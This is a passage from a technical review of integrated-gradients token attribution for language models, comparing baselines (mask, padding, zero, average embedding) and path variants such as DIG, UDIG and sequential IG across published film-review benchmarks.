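Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argued for the mask token. The padding token's embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a meaningful word, and IG would then underrate that word. The mask token replaced random words throughout training, so its embedding should ideally be about equally close to every word, but Enguehard didn't measure these distances. An intuitive objection is that a trained token carries information, since BERT's mask token marks a position where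 a word belongs.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, but for a partly contradictory reason. They suspect that training does change the padding embedding, and that this moves the model's output away from zero. They measured the output for inputs made up entirely of one token:

| Input | Length 1 | Length 10 | Length 25 | Length 50 | Length 100 |
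|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

For a 25-token review with an output of 2, the attributions sum to 1.95 with the mask baseline and 1.20 with the padding baseline. For very short texts, neither baseline produces an output near zero.

The unknown token stands for text that the tokenizer cannot represent. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, suggest that it has an advantage over the mask token because unknown tokens still appear during a classifier's fine-tuning, whereas masks appear only in BERT's pretraining. They were explaining results for LIME, which hides random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the outputs. However, many current tokenizers can break any text into bytes, so unknown tokens almost never appear in training and the models learn little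 about them.

### How the candidates compare in tests

Enguehard ran plain IG with the mask baseline and the padding baseline on three models and three sets of film reviews. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

| Dataset | Model | Comprehensiveness, mask | Comprehensiveness, padding | Sufficiency, mask | Sufficiency, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.445 | 0.251 | 0.151 | 0.273 |
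| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 0.405 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.315 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.345 | 0.235 | 0.352 | 0.398 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.534 | 0.186 | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.441 | 0.169 | 0.033 | 0.114 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.302 | 0.117 | 0.224 | 0.288 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.341 | 0.208 | 0.163 | 0.190 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.354 | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.312 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.307 | 0.201 | 0.410 | 0.414 |

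The mask baseline scored best in every comparison, and on IMDB it more than doubled comprehensiveness. It also scored best on log-odds, but those results are harder to interpret. Gradient times input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds score for BERT on SST-2 changed from −0.263 in the mask results to −0.454 in the padding results. The test probably replaced words with a different token in each set of results, and using a baseline's own token may favour that baseline. The comprehensiveness of gradient times input hardly changed, so the gains in the table are more credible.

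In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the mask token. They studied BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that measures how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. On tweets, film reviews and personal stories, all four baselines performed similarly, but mask was significantly the worst on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zero, padding and the average embedding were about equally good. Mask gave the least faithful scores even though its calculation was the most accurate, as measured by relative Delta. They chose the zero vector, partly because it kept the baseline output closest to zero for texts of most lengths.

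RoBERTa appears in both studies, so the architecture alone can't explain the disagreement. The task may matter, because fine-tuning changes how a model responds to a row of mask tokens. A baseline that suits a sentiment classifier may not suit a model trained for another task.

Bastings and colleagues used a different test, one with a known correct answer. They added invented tokens to some of the training texts so that one or two of these tokens determined the label. A model trained on these texts classified new examples containing the tokens almost perfectly, while a model trained only on the original texts did no better than chance. The first model must therefore rely on the invented tokens, and a faithful method should rank them at the top. Precision is the share of the top places occupied by these tokens. The averages below cover three datasets with three kinds of shortcut each, with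 logits as the attribution target. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes a text word by word.

| IG baseline | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Padding | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Mask (BERT) or unknown (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The choice of baseline made little difference for the LSTM but a large one for BERT. Because this test deletes nothing, the mask baseline's lead over padding can't come from the test and the baseline sharing a replacement token. But padding beat mask on the simplest SST-2 shortcut, 0.79 to 0.71, and mask's average fell to 0.46 when the target was a probability instead of a logit. Even the best IG setting scored far below the length of the plain gradient, which averaged 0.98 on BERT.

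With the zero baseline, IG on BERT had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine cases, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000. Normalisation could explain this. If the output stays the same when all the embeddings shrink to a fraction $\alpha$ of their size, the gradients at that point are the original gradients divided by $\alpha$, so each step gives the gradient times input scores multiplied by $1/\alpha$. Averaging these scores keeps the tokens in the same order, regardless of the number of steps.

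### Average embeddings and averages over baselines

The average embedding is the mean of all rows in the embedding table. It favours no particular word and avoids the extreme behaviour near the zero vector. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), replacing dropped tokens with zero vectors during continued training of a decoder-only model often made gradients explode, and using the average embedding instead solved the problem. IG does not train the model, but from a zero baseline it also computes gradients close to the zero vector. However, the average embedding is not the embedding of any token, and nothing in training makes the model treat it as missing text.

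Another option is to draw each position's token uniformly at random from the vocabulary, much like the random-noise images tested in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Every vector in the baseline is a real embedding, but the text is gibberish full of rare word pieces, which may itself shift the model's output. A random token that happens to resemble the real one can also hide the real token's influence. Two draws can therefore give noticeably different scores for the same text.

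Averaging over many baselines reduces this noise. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues that the 2020 article describes, does this for any distribution $D$ of baselines:

$$\mathrm{EG}_{t,i} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\right].$$

Each sample consists of one baseline from $D$ and one random point on the line from that baseline to the input. The scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$. If $D$ is a set of ordinary film reviews, the scores explain why the model rated this review differently from a typical one.

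Averaging attributions over several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. For $F(x) = x^2$ and an input of 3, baselines of −1 and 1 each give an attribution of $9 - 1 = 8$, so the average attribution is 8. The average baseline is 0, which gives an attribution of 9.

Expected gradients takes more computation than IG with one baseline because it converges more slowly for the same number of gradients. With text, the seventh word of one review has no particular relation to the seventh word of another, so the individual comparisons are arbitrary even if their average is useful. The user also still has to choose $D$. In the 2020 article's tests on images, training images and uniform noise did better than most alternatives when the test removed the highest-scored pixels. All the choices performed about the same when the test removed a whole region, and the article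 does not name a best baseline.

### Fitting the baseline to the model

Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes between baselines that look uninformative to people, such as a black image, baselines that are typical of the data, and baselines that are uninformative to the model. Tan proposes to find the last kind directly, as the input on which the model is least certain:

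$$x' = \arg\max_x H(p(x)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j.$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all classes have equal probability. Gradient ascent finds such an input, which then serves as the baseline for every prediction of that model. On artificial data where Tan knew which features determined the label, IG came closest to the correct answer with baselines near the point of highest entropy. Experiments on handwritten digits gave a similar result, although they judged IG against a vote among several attribution methods. For some networks the point of highest entropy lay near zero, which may be why zero baselines often work. For others it lay elsewhere, and the best baseline tended to shift with it.

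Tan tested no text models, and the idea fits text generation badly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, maximum entropy gives each token a probability of 0.00002, but a language model with no information about the text would still give common words higher probabilities than rare ones. Gradient ascent could also produce the kind of artificial input that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about, which gives the desired output but contains plenty of hidden signal. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* also uses the model to compute a baseline, by altering the input, and argues that fixed baselines introduce false assumptions about colour and texture. Its evidence also comes from images.

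A less extreme choice is a baseline with a neutral prediction, such as a review that the classifier rates 0.5. Shapley values also depend on a set of reference inputs, which people often choose because it is representative or takes little compute to use. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that the comparison being explained should determine the set. To explain why a model gave a certain output rather than its unconditional prediction, the one it would make without knowing the input, Hentschel argues that the reference should come from a localised part of the observed data.

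A text can get a neutral prediction without being neutral. A review may score 0.5 because it has no opinion or because it mixes strong praise with strong criticism. If the mixed review were the baseline, a word of praise that appears at the same position in both the baseline and the text under study would get a low attribution.

### Decoder-only models

Most decoder-only models have no mask token, which is the best-supported baseline for BERT. For GPT-2, Enguehard recommends padding, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest either padding or the zero vector for GPT models. Neither study tested its recommendation on a decoder-only model.

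GPT-2 has no padding token, so people commonly use its end-of-text token instead. In training, that token separates documents. With a baseline of end-of-text tokens, the attributions therefore explain why the output differs from what the model would predict at the start of a new document. That comparison is reasonable for the opening of an article but odd for the fifth turn of a conversation.

A padding baseline also makes the model process vectors that it normally ignores. An attention mask, a list of positions to ignore, usually hides padding from the rest of the text, but IG has to leave these positions visible because the real tokens gradually appear there. Hiding them only at the baseline would make the output jump when they became visible, and the gradients would miss that part of the change.

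Software can choose the baseline without the user noticing. Captum, the PyTorch library that Aghababaei and colleagues used, fills in zeros if the user supplies no baseline. When the inputs are embeddings, the baseline is the zero vector. When the inputs are token IDs and the user asks for scores at the embedding layer, every position in the baseline holds token number 0, which is padding in BERT, the start-of-text marker in RoBERTa and an exclamation mark in GPT-2.

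Diffusion language models do learn a representation of missing text, because they are trained to restore texts in which a random share of the tokens, up to all of them, is masked. BERT's training masks only about 15% of the tokens, so an all-mask input is unusual for BERT but not for a diffusion model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses this property in Steerling-8B, whose masking objective trains it to treat a mask as "no information at this position". *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) masks the prompt to form the baseline and explains the log-probability of the tokens generated so far. A positive score means that a prompt token raises this log-probability, and a negative score that it lowers it.

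### Tokens and positions that stay fixed

A baseline needn't replace every token. In their translation example, Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers and set all other embeddings to zero. Aghababaei and colleagues kept the classification, separator and padding tokens. Kept tokens always score zero, however much the output depends on them. They still affect the output at the baseline and the gradients of the other tokens.

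Chat prompts contain template tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the baseline replaces these tokens, the model may no longer process the input as a conversation, and the scores mix the effect of the user's words with the effect of the chat format. If the baseline keeps the template and replaces only the user's words, the scores explain the difference between the model's response to this message and its response to a blank one. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, should likewise stay in the baseline if the question is about the user's message, and change if the question is about the instructions.

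BERT adds a position vector to each word's embedding, so setting the sum to zero removes the word order along with the words. *Beyond Attention* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a model of microbial communities, where each input vector is the sum of a species embedding and an abundance embedding. Its baseline keeps the species embedding and replaces the abundance embedding with the one the model learned for zero abundance. Many decoder-only models encode position inside the attention layers, so replacing a token's embedding leaves its position intact, whereas deleting the token would shift all the later ones.

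### Is there a right baseline?

The microbial model has an obvious baseline because a species can be absent from a sample, and the model has learned to represent that absence. A task can also provide a baseline when its input has a natural alternative. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses IG to score connections inside models, and compares each prompt with an altered version that changes the correct answer. It alters prompts the same way for decoder-only and diffusion models, rather than masking text in models that have a mask token. If the same approach were used to score tokens, comparing "The capital of France is" with the baseline "The capital of Germany is" would explain why the model prefers "Paris" to "Berlin".

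The altered prompt doesn't need to be a neutral baseline. Every baseline carries assumptions, but this is mainly a problem for people who want an explanation without specifying an alternative. A more practical limitation is that words shared by the two prompts get no score, so this baseline can't reveal that the model relied on a shared word such as "capital".

Open-ended generation, such as a request for a poem, often has no obvious alternative input to use as a baseline. The choice is then partly a convention, and the studies that compared baselines for token scores used BERT-type classifiers and LSTMs, so they can't settle it for decoder-only models. Users can at least state the baseline, report the model's output on it and repeat the calculation with a second one. If a token ranks high with end-of-text tokens as the baseline but not with the average embedding, its score may depend more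 on the baseline than on the text.

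## Does it help to keep the path close to real words?

IG requires a choice of path from the baseline to the text, as well as a choice of baseline. Most points on a straight line between the two match no token's embedding, and Sanyal and Ren argued that gradients at such points may misrepresent the model. Their method, discretized integrated gradients (DIG), uses a nonlinear path whose points lie closer to the embeddings of actual tokens.

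### What happens on the straight line

Liu and colleagues examined the gradients at individual points along the line. In their example, Llama 3.2 1B predicts the word "liberal". The length of the plain gradient identifies "Columbia" as the influential token, but IG with a baseline of zero vectors assigned most of the attribution to the opening tokens. At 1% of the way from the baseline to the text, the gradients were large and concentrated on those opening tokens, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The points near the baseline dominated the average, and Liu and colleagues concluded that IG performs poorly for large language models.

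The zero vector causes part of the problem, because normalisation makes gradients grow as embeddings shrink. Points near a zero baseline can therefore dominate the average even when many word embeddings lie nearby. In one of Liu and colleagues' twelve settings, German translation with Gemma 3 4B, straight-line IG also scored best of all the methods they tested.

The blends that models handled well in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* were of related words, whereas a line from padding to "good" has a meaningful word at only one end. The diffusion model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* was trained on tokens that were either completely masked or left alone, so its training included both ends of the line from the mask token to a real token, but not the partly masked embeddings between them. The paper therefore overstates the case when it describes this line as a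 path of states on which the model was trained.

### How DIG builds its path

Sanyal and Ren measure the distance between a path and the vocabulary with the word-approximation error (WAE). For a word $w$ with interpolation points $w^1,\dots,w^m$ and a vocabulary $V$ of token embeddings,

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\ \min_{v \in V}\ \lVert w^k - v \rVert.$$

The WAE of a text is the average over its words. A path that jumped from one real embedding to another would have a WAE of zero, but its coordinates would move back and forth. DIG therefore requires a monotone path, on which each coordinate moves only towards its baseline value. Completeness holds for any piecewise smooth path, monotone or not, although Sanyal and Ren say that the sum approximating the integral needs a monotone one. On a monotone path, a coordinate with the same value in the baseline and the text can't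 move, so it always scores zero.

The algorithm starts at the word and works back towards the baseline:

1. It looks up the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary. The main DistilBERT setting used 500.
2. It picks one neighbour as the anchor.
3. It keeps every coordinate of the anchor that lies between the word and the baseline. It replaces every other coordinate with the value $1/m$ of the way from the word to the baseline.
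4. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search for the following point starts from the anchor.

There are two rules for picking the anchor. Greedy adjusts every neighbour and then picks the one that moved least. MaxCount picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

Suppose the word is at $(4, 3)$, the baseline is at $(0, 0)$ and $m$ is 10. The word has two neighbours.

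| Neighbour | Coordinates in range | Adjusted point | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at $(3, 3.5)$ | first | $(3, 2.7)$ | 0.80 |
| B at $(4.2, 3.1)$ | none | $(3.6, 2.7)$ | 0.72 |

MaxCount picks A and Greedy picks B. The adjusted version of B is the point one tenth of the way along the straight line, so Greedy does not bend the path here.

Once the points are in place, DIG multiplies the gradient at each point by the step to the next point and adds up the products:

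$$\mathrm{DIG}_i \approx \sum_{k} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big).$$

If MaxCount selects A and the gradient at $(3, 2.7)$ is $(0.5, -0.2)$, the step from that point to the word adds $0.5 \cdot 1 - 0.2 \cdot 0.3 = 0.44$ to the token's score. When the points are evenly spaced on a straight line, the formula gives ordinary IG.

BERT's embeddings have 768 dimensions, and a neighbour would rarely have all of them in range. The adjustment therefore almost always moves the point away from the anchor, so the final path runs near words without passing through them.

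The monotone rule also makes the path depend on the coordinate axes. Take a word at $(1, 1)$, a baseline at $(0, 0)$ and an anchor at $(0.9, 0.5)$, which needs no adjustment. Rotating the space by 45 degrees moves the word to $(1.41, 0)$ and the anchor to $(0.99, -0.28)$. The baseline and word now both have a second coordinate of 0, so the anchor's is out of range and DIG changes it. A network whose next layer undid the rotation would give the same outputs as the original. Straight-line IG would give each token the same total in both networks, but DIG could give different totals. DIG satisfies implementation invariance only for networks that have the same embeddings.

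### Results on film reviews

Sanyal and Ren tested DIG on DistilBERT, RoBERTa and BERT, each fine-tuned on three sets of film reviews. They used all 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 and 2,000 reviews from each of the other two sets, and removed or kept the top 20% of words. IG and DIG both started from padding, so they differed only in the path. Lower log-odds are better.

| Dataset | Model | Log-odds, IG | Log-odds, Greedy | Log-odds, MaxCount | WAE, IG | WAE, Greedy | WAE, MaxCount |
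|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.222 | −1.259 | 0.344 | 0.229 | 0.227 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | −0.738 | −0.756 | −0.826 | 0.669 | 0.460 | 0.439 |
| SST-2 | BERT | −0.670 | −0.879 | −0.777 | 0.302 | 0.249 | 0.173 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.446 | −0.878 | −0.795 | 0.379 | 0.256 | 0.255 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −0.733 | −0.683 | −0.470 | 0.708 | 0.484 | 0.470 |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.641 | −1.152 | −0.995 | 0.333 | 0.287 | 0.190 |
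| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.501 | −0.467 | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.230 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.368 | −0.393 | −0.361 | 0.677 | 0.465 | 0.444 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.789 | −1.056 | −0.874 | 0.305 | 0.251 | 0.178 |

The better DIG variant beat IG on log-odds in eight of the nine settings. For DistilBERT on IMDB, it nearly doubled the log-odds score and raised comprehensiveness from 0.182 to 0.319. The gains on RoBERTa were small, and its scores on IMDB got worse even though DIG cut the WAE by about a third.

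Sanyal and Ren's sufficiency results don't support their claim that DIG outperformed the comparison methods on all metrics in those eight settings. For BERT, on each of the three datasets, either gradient times input or GradientShap, which approximates IG by random sampling, had better sufficiency than DIG. The size of DIG's gain also depends on the percentage of words removed in the test. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, IG and DIG were about equally good at finding the top 5% of words, and they differed only as the test removed more.

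The improvement doesn't clearly come from staying close to real words, because a lower WAE didn't consistently go with better log-odds. MaxCount had the lowest WAE in all nine settings, yet Greedy had the better log-odds in seven of them. Sanyal and Ren report an average correlation of 0.32 between WAE and log-odds, ranging from −0.68 for RoBERTa on IMDB to 1.00 for DistilBERT on SST-2. They call this weak and don't claim that one causes the other.

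Even 0.32 is hard to interpret because each correlation is computed from only three points (IG, Greedy and MaxCount), so a value near 1 can easily arise by chance. One of the nine values also seems to be wrong. Sanyal and Ren report 0.00 for RoBERTa on SST-2, but the scores in the table above give about 0.72. Using that value would raise the average to 0.40.

An ablation with DistilBERT tested whether the search for anchors matters. One variant drew each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary, and another from the word's neighbours.

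| Log-odds | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.446 | −0.424 |
| Random anchor from the vocabulary | −0.834 | −0.474 |
| Random anchor from the neighbours | −0.854 | −0.460 |
| Best search rule | −0.878 | −0.501 |

On IMDB, random anchors achieved 90% of the improvement over IG. On Rotten Tomatoes they achieved about 65%, and anchors from the whole vocabulary did slightly better than anchors from the neighbourhood. Sanyal and Ren take the success of random anchors as evidence that staying near any words at all improves the explanation. But the results are equally consistent with the benefit coming from leaving the straight line or taking uneven steps. A monotone path that bent at random without anchors could have distinguished these explanations, but they didn't test one.

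People also preferred DIG's explanations to IG's. Annotators saw 50 short sentences from each of two datasets, with words highlighted according to DIG, IG and GradientShap, and ranked the three methods by how well the highlights justified the model's prediction. DIG had a significantly better average rank than IG on both datasets. This is evidence that DIG's highlights are plausible, but not that they are faithful, because a method that always highlighted emotional adjectives would probably have done well too.

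### Why extra steps do not refine the path

Extra steps make IG's sum more accurate, but for DIG a larger $m$ means more hops from anchor to anchor. The result is a longer chain of words and therefore a different path with a different integral to approximate. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, where extra steps lowered IG's Delta, they raised DIG's:

| Steps | Delta, DIG | Log-odds, DIG |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3% | −1.252 |
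| 30 | 4.9% | −1.259 |
| 100 | 9.8% | −1.258 |
| 300 | 11.0% | −1.242 |

Sanyal and Ren suggest that longer paths are harder to approximate. The adjustment rule may also contribute, because the search doesn't guarantee that the path gets near the baseline before the last step. If no anchor brings a coordinate into range, then with $m = 30$ each adjustment moves it one thirtieth of the remaining distance. After 28 intermediate points, 39% of the original distance is left, and the last step must cover all of it. With $m = 300$ the last step still covers 37%, so increasing $m$ hardly shrinks it.

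Their remedy is up-sampling, which keeps the chosen points and inserts the midpoint between each pair of neighbours on the path, roughly doubling the number of gradients. A factor of 2 applies this step twice, and a factor of 3 applies it three times. The path now stays the same while the spacing gets finer, as in IG. Starting from 30 points, a factor of 3 gives 233 points and lowers Delta from 4.9% to 1.9%. The WAE hardly changes, going from 0.227 to 0.233.

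As the integral along the bent path became more accurate, log-odds got slightly worse, from −1.259 to −1.181, meaning the ranking was slightly less faithful by this measure. The change is small compared with DIG's lead over IG, but it makes it harder to credit that lead to the integral itself.

### Spacing the anchors evenly

Sinha Roy and Kundu saw a related weakness in DIG. Each search starts from the previous anchor, so the points can end up far from both the word and the baseline, or bunch together. Their method, uniform discretized integrated gradients (UDIG), first places evenly spaced points on the straight line. It then uses the same Greedy and MaxCount rules to pick an anchor from the words near each point, and applies the same monotone adjustment. This keeps the path close to the line. UDIG also replaces the padding baseline with the mask token.

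The experiment compared UDIG with IG and DIG on the three sets of reviews, with an up-sampling factor of 1 for the discrete paths. The last two columns give the median Delta.

| Dataset | Model | Log-odds, IG | Log-odds, DIG | Log-odds, UDIG | Delta, DIG | Delta, UDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | −0.950 | −1.229 | −1.653 | 33% | 25% |
| SST-2 | BERT | −0.670 | −0.835 | −1.024 | 44% | 26% |
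| IMDB | DistilBERT | −0.569 | −0.566 | −0.966 | 30% | 20% |
| IMDB | BERT | −0.598 | −0.739 | −1.082 | 110% | 15% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.424 | −0.482 | −0.531 | 35% | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −0.935 | −0.912 | −1.073 | 72% | 26% |

UDIG had the best log-odds throughout. DIG's results were less favourable than in the 2021 paper. Its large gain on IMDB with DistilBERT disappeared, and DIG was slightly worse than IG on Rotten Tomatoes with BERT. The two papers used different samples of reviews, which may explain some of the difference.

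They also tested 950 questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer is a span of a given passage. They explained the predicted start and end separately and masked the top 50% of tokens. For the start, sufficiency was 0.472 for IG, 0.523 for DIG and 0.446 for UDIG, where lower is better. Comprehensiveness differed by less than 0.02 across the three methods. DIG was worse than IG on both measures, for both the start and the end.

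With 30 steps each, UDIG takes about six times as long as IG because of the extra search, so Sinha Roy and Kundu also compared the methods at equal running time on Rotten Tomatoes. UDIG with 10 steps scored −1.128 in log-odds, compared with −0.936 for IG with 60 steps and −0.912 for DIG with 30. Oddly, UDIG did better with 10 steps than with 30.

The Delta figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier paper. Sanyal and Ren chose their settings to keep the average Delta below 5%, and they report 3.7% for DistilBERT on SST-2 with an up-sampling factor of 1. Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median of 33% for the same model, dataset and factor, although both papers give the same log-odds score of −1.229. Using a median instead of an average would not normally raise the figure, because a median is less sensitive to extreme cases. The two papers may have divided the gap by different quantities.

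If Delta has its usual meaning, a value of 110% makes the totals useless. For a review that raises the output by 2, the scores would add up to either −0.2 or 4.2. UDIG's values of 15% to 31% are also far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues treated as a good approximation. The token ranking may still be useful, as the erasure tests suggest, but a reader can't take a score of 0.5 to mean that the token raised the output by 0.5.

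### Did the path or the baseline cause the gain?

On SST-2, Sinha Roy and Kundu's results for plain IG match Sanyal and Ren's 2021 results to three decimal places for both models and all three measures. Sanyal and Ren used a padding baseline, while UDIG used a mask baseline. The comparison between plain IG and UDIG therefore changes both the path and the baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu don't report results for plain IG with mask or UDIG with padding.

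The baseline alone could account for the improvement. In Enguehard's tests of plain IG, the mask baseline gave higher comprehensiveness than padding in every setting, and its scores are higher than UDIG's in all six settings that the two studies share. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, for example, plain IG with the mask baseline scored 0.445 and UDIG scored 0.389. Scores from separate studies are not strictly comparable, but the two studies' padding scores for this setting are close, at 0.251 and 0.248. Enguehard also compared DIG with other methods, using the mask baseline for all of them, in a study of a different kind of path, which the next section describes.

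Research on images has run into the same confound. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, examined methods that replace the straight line from a black image with a curved path produced by an image generator. Such methods usually change the starting image too. Kavak and Wachinger separate the two choices by writing any path as a straight line plus a deviation that is zero at both ends:

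$$\gamma(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,x' + \alpha x + \xi(\alpha), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0.$$

As in any path method, the deviation $\xi$ leaves the total attribution unchanged. It can move credit between features, but only when they interact. If the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every path gives the same scores.

The same reasoning applies to whole tokens. If a classifier added up one independent contribution per token, $F = \sum_t h_t(x_t)$, each token's total would be $h_t(x_t) - h_t(x'_t)$ on any path. This would hold even if the gradients along the way were erratic, because the errors on the way out of a strange region would cancel those on the way in. DIG and IG could disagree only through approximation errors. Strange points between words therefore matter for exact token scores only when tokens influence each other's effect, as "not" and "good" do. Transformers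 have many such interactions, so the original concern still applies to them.

Kavak and Wachinger then ran the experiment that is missing for UDIG. Using two image generators, two classifiers and three datasets, they compared each curved path with a straight line between the same endpoints. With one generator, the straight line was significantly better in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With the other, whose paths were straighter to begin with, it was better in 10, worse in 13 and not detectably different in 25. Averaging IG over 16 random baselines also beat averaging over 16 different paths from one baseline, by 40 comparisons to 1. These results show that an improvement from a better baseline can easily be mistaken for one from a better path. They don't show that DIG's path is useless, because the curves tested here followed the output of image generators rather than nearby words.

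### Real words in unreal combinations

DIG chooses the points for each position separately, so the sequence as a whole could be gibberish even if every vector along the path were close to a real word. For "a lovely film", the anchors partway along might be "an", "adorable" and "footage", and later ones might be unrelated to each other. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that their search doesn't strongly enforce the meaning of the altered sentence, and they see this as a possible reason for the weak correlation with WAE.

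A genetic model shows the difference between valid parts and valid combinations. In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) studied a classifier for Parkinson's disease that reads 1,654 genetic variants. Each variant has one of three values, and the model looks up a learned embedding for each value, much as a language model does for tokens. Their method connects the baseline to the patient through complete genotypes of people in the training data, joined by straight segments.

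They ranked the variants with each method and then reset the top ones. The area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, was 0.48 for straight-line IG, 0.43 for DIG and 0.39 for the path through real people. In simulated data with known causal variants, the three methods performed almost identically when the variants had independent effects, as the theory predicts. When the variants interacted, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the ranking found the causal variants, was 0.31 for IG, 0.44 for DIG and 0.57 for the path through real people. The gradients' variance from step to step was also about a tenth as large on the path through real people as on the straight line.

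These results are the best support for the idea behind discrete paths, although the real data came from only 217 people. They also suggest that DIG is only a partial solution. The remedy is hard to apply to text. Every person in the genetic data has the same 1,654 variants in the same order, so one genotype can serve as an intermediate point on a path to another. Two sentences rarely correspond position by position, and few datasets contain a series of real sentences leading from a user's prompt to a row of padding tokens.

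### Decoder-only models

There appear to be no published tests of DIG or UDIG on decoder-only models. Inseq, an open-source toolkit for explaining text generation, includes DIG, so users can run it on generative models. But the evidence that DIG improves on IG comes from BERT-type models.

DIG's results might not carry over to other models. Its largest gains came with a padding baseline, which many decoder-only models never learned to interpret, and the path has to end at that baseline however close it stays to real words along the way. The gains also varied between models, since DIG helped DistilBERT but did little for RoBERTa. A convincing test would compare DIG with straight-line IG from the same baseline and with paths through random anchors, because random anchors alone produced most of the improvement on IMDB.

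## Should tokens be interpolated one at a time?

IG and DIG both move every token towards the baseline at the same time, so partway along the path every word has partly disappeared. Enguehard objects that the resulting text may have no clear meaning, or a very different meaning from the original. Take "the plot is not bad". If the model stops responding to "not" before it stops responding to "bad", it will treat some points on the path as "the plot is bad". Both methods then include the gradients from those points in an average that should explain a positive prediction.

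Enguehard's alternative, sequential integrated gradients (SIG), moves one token at a time and leaves the rest of the text as it is.

### How sequential IG works

Each token gets its own baseline. For token $t$, the baseline $\bar x^{(t)}$ is the original text with the mask embedding $b$ in place of $x_t$. The score for coordinate $i$ of that token is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{t,i} = (x_{t,i} - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar x^{(t)} + \alpha(x - \bar x^{(t)})\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, d\alpha.$$

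This is ordinary IG on a line along which only one embedding changes. The program repeats the calculation for every token, then adds up each token's coordinates and normalises the results across the text:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_t = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{SIG}_{t,i}}{\lVert \mathrm{SIG} \rVert}.$$

The denominator is the same positive number for every token in a text, so normalising changes the size of the scores but not their ranking.

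### Results with the mask baseline

Enguehard followed Sanyal and Ren's experiment on film reviews but used the mask token as the baseline for every method that needs one. IG and SIG used 50 steps, and DIG used 30. Lower log-odds and higher comprehensiveness are better.

| Dataset | Model | Log-odds, IG | Log-odds, DIG | Log-odds, SIG | Comp., IG | Comp., DIG | Comp., SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
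| SST-2 | DistilBERT | −1.96 | −1.69 | −2.02 | 0.445 | 0.384 | 0.473 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | −1.44 | −0.824 | −1.62 | 0.405 | 0.263 | 0.440 |
| SST-2 | BERT | −0.981 | −0.777 | −1.19 | 0.345 | 0.287 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | −1.50 | −0.779 | −1.95 | 0.534 | 0.304 | 0.564 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | −1.35 | −0.663 | −1.37 | 0.441 | 0.186 | 0.404 |
| IMDB | BERT | −1.58 | −1.06 | −2.12 | 0.302 | 0.207 | 0.364 |
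| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | −0.540 | −0.487 | −0.533 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | −0.787 | −0.426 | −0.869 | 0.354 | 0.223 | 0.361 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | −1.19 | −1.05 | −1.52 | 0.307 | 0.293 | 0.390 |

SIG beat IG in 23 of 27 comparisons when sufficiency is also counted. IG did better on comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB, on log-odds and comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, and on sufficiency for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes (0.242 against SIG's 0.251).

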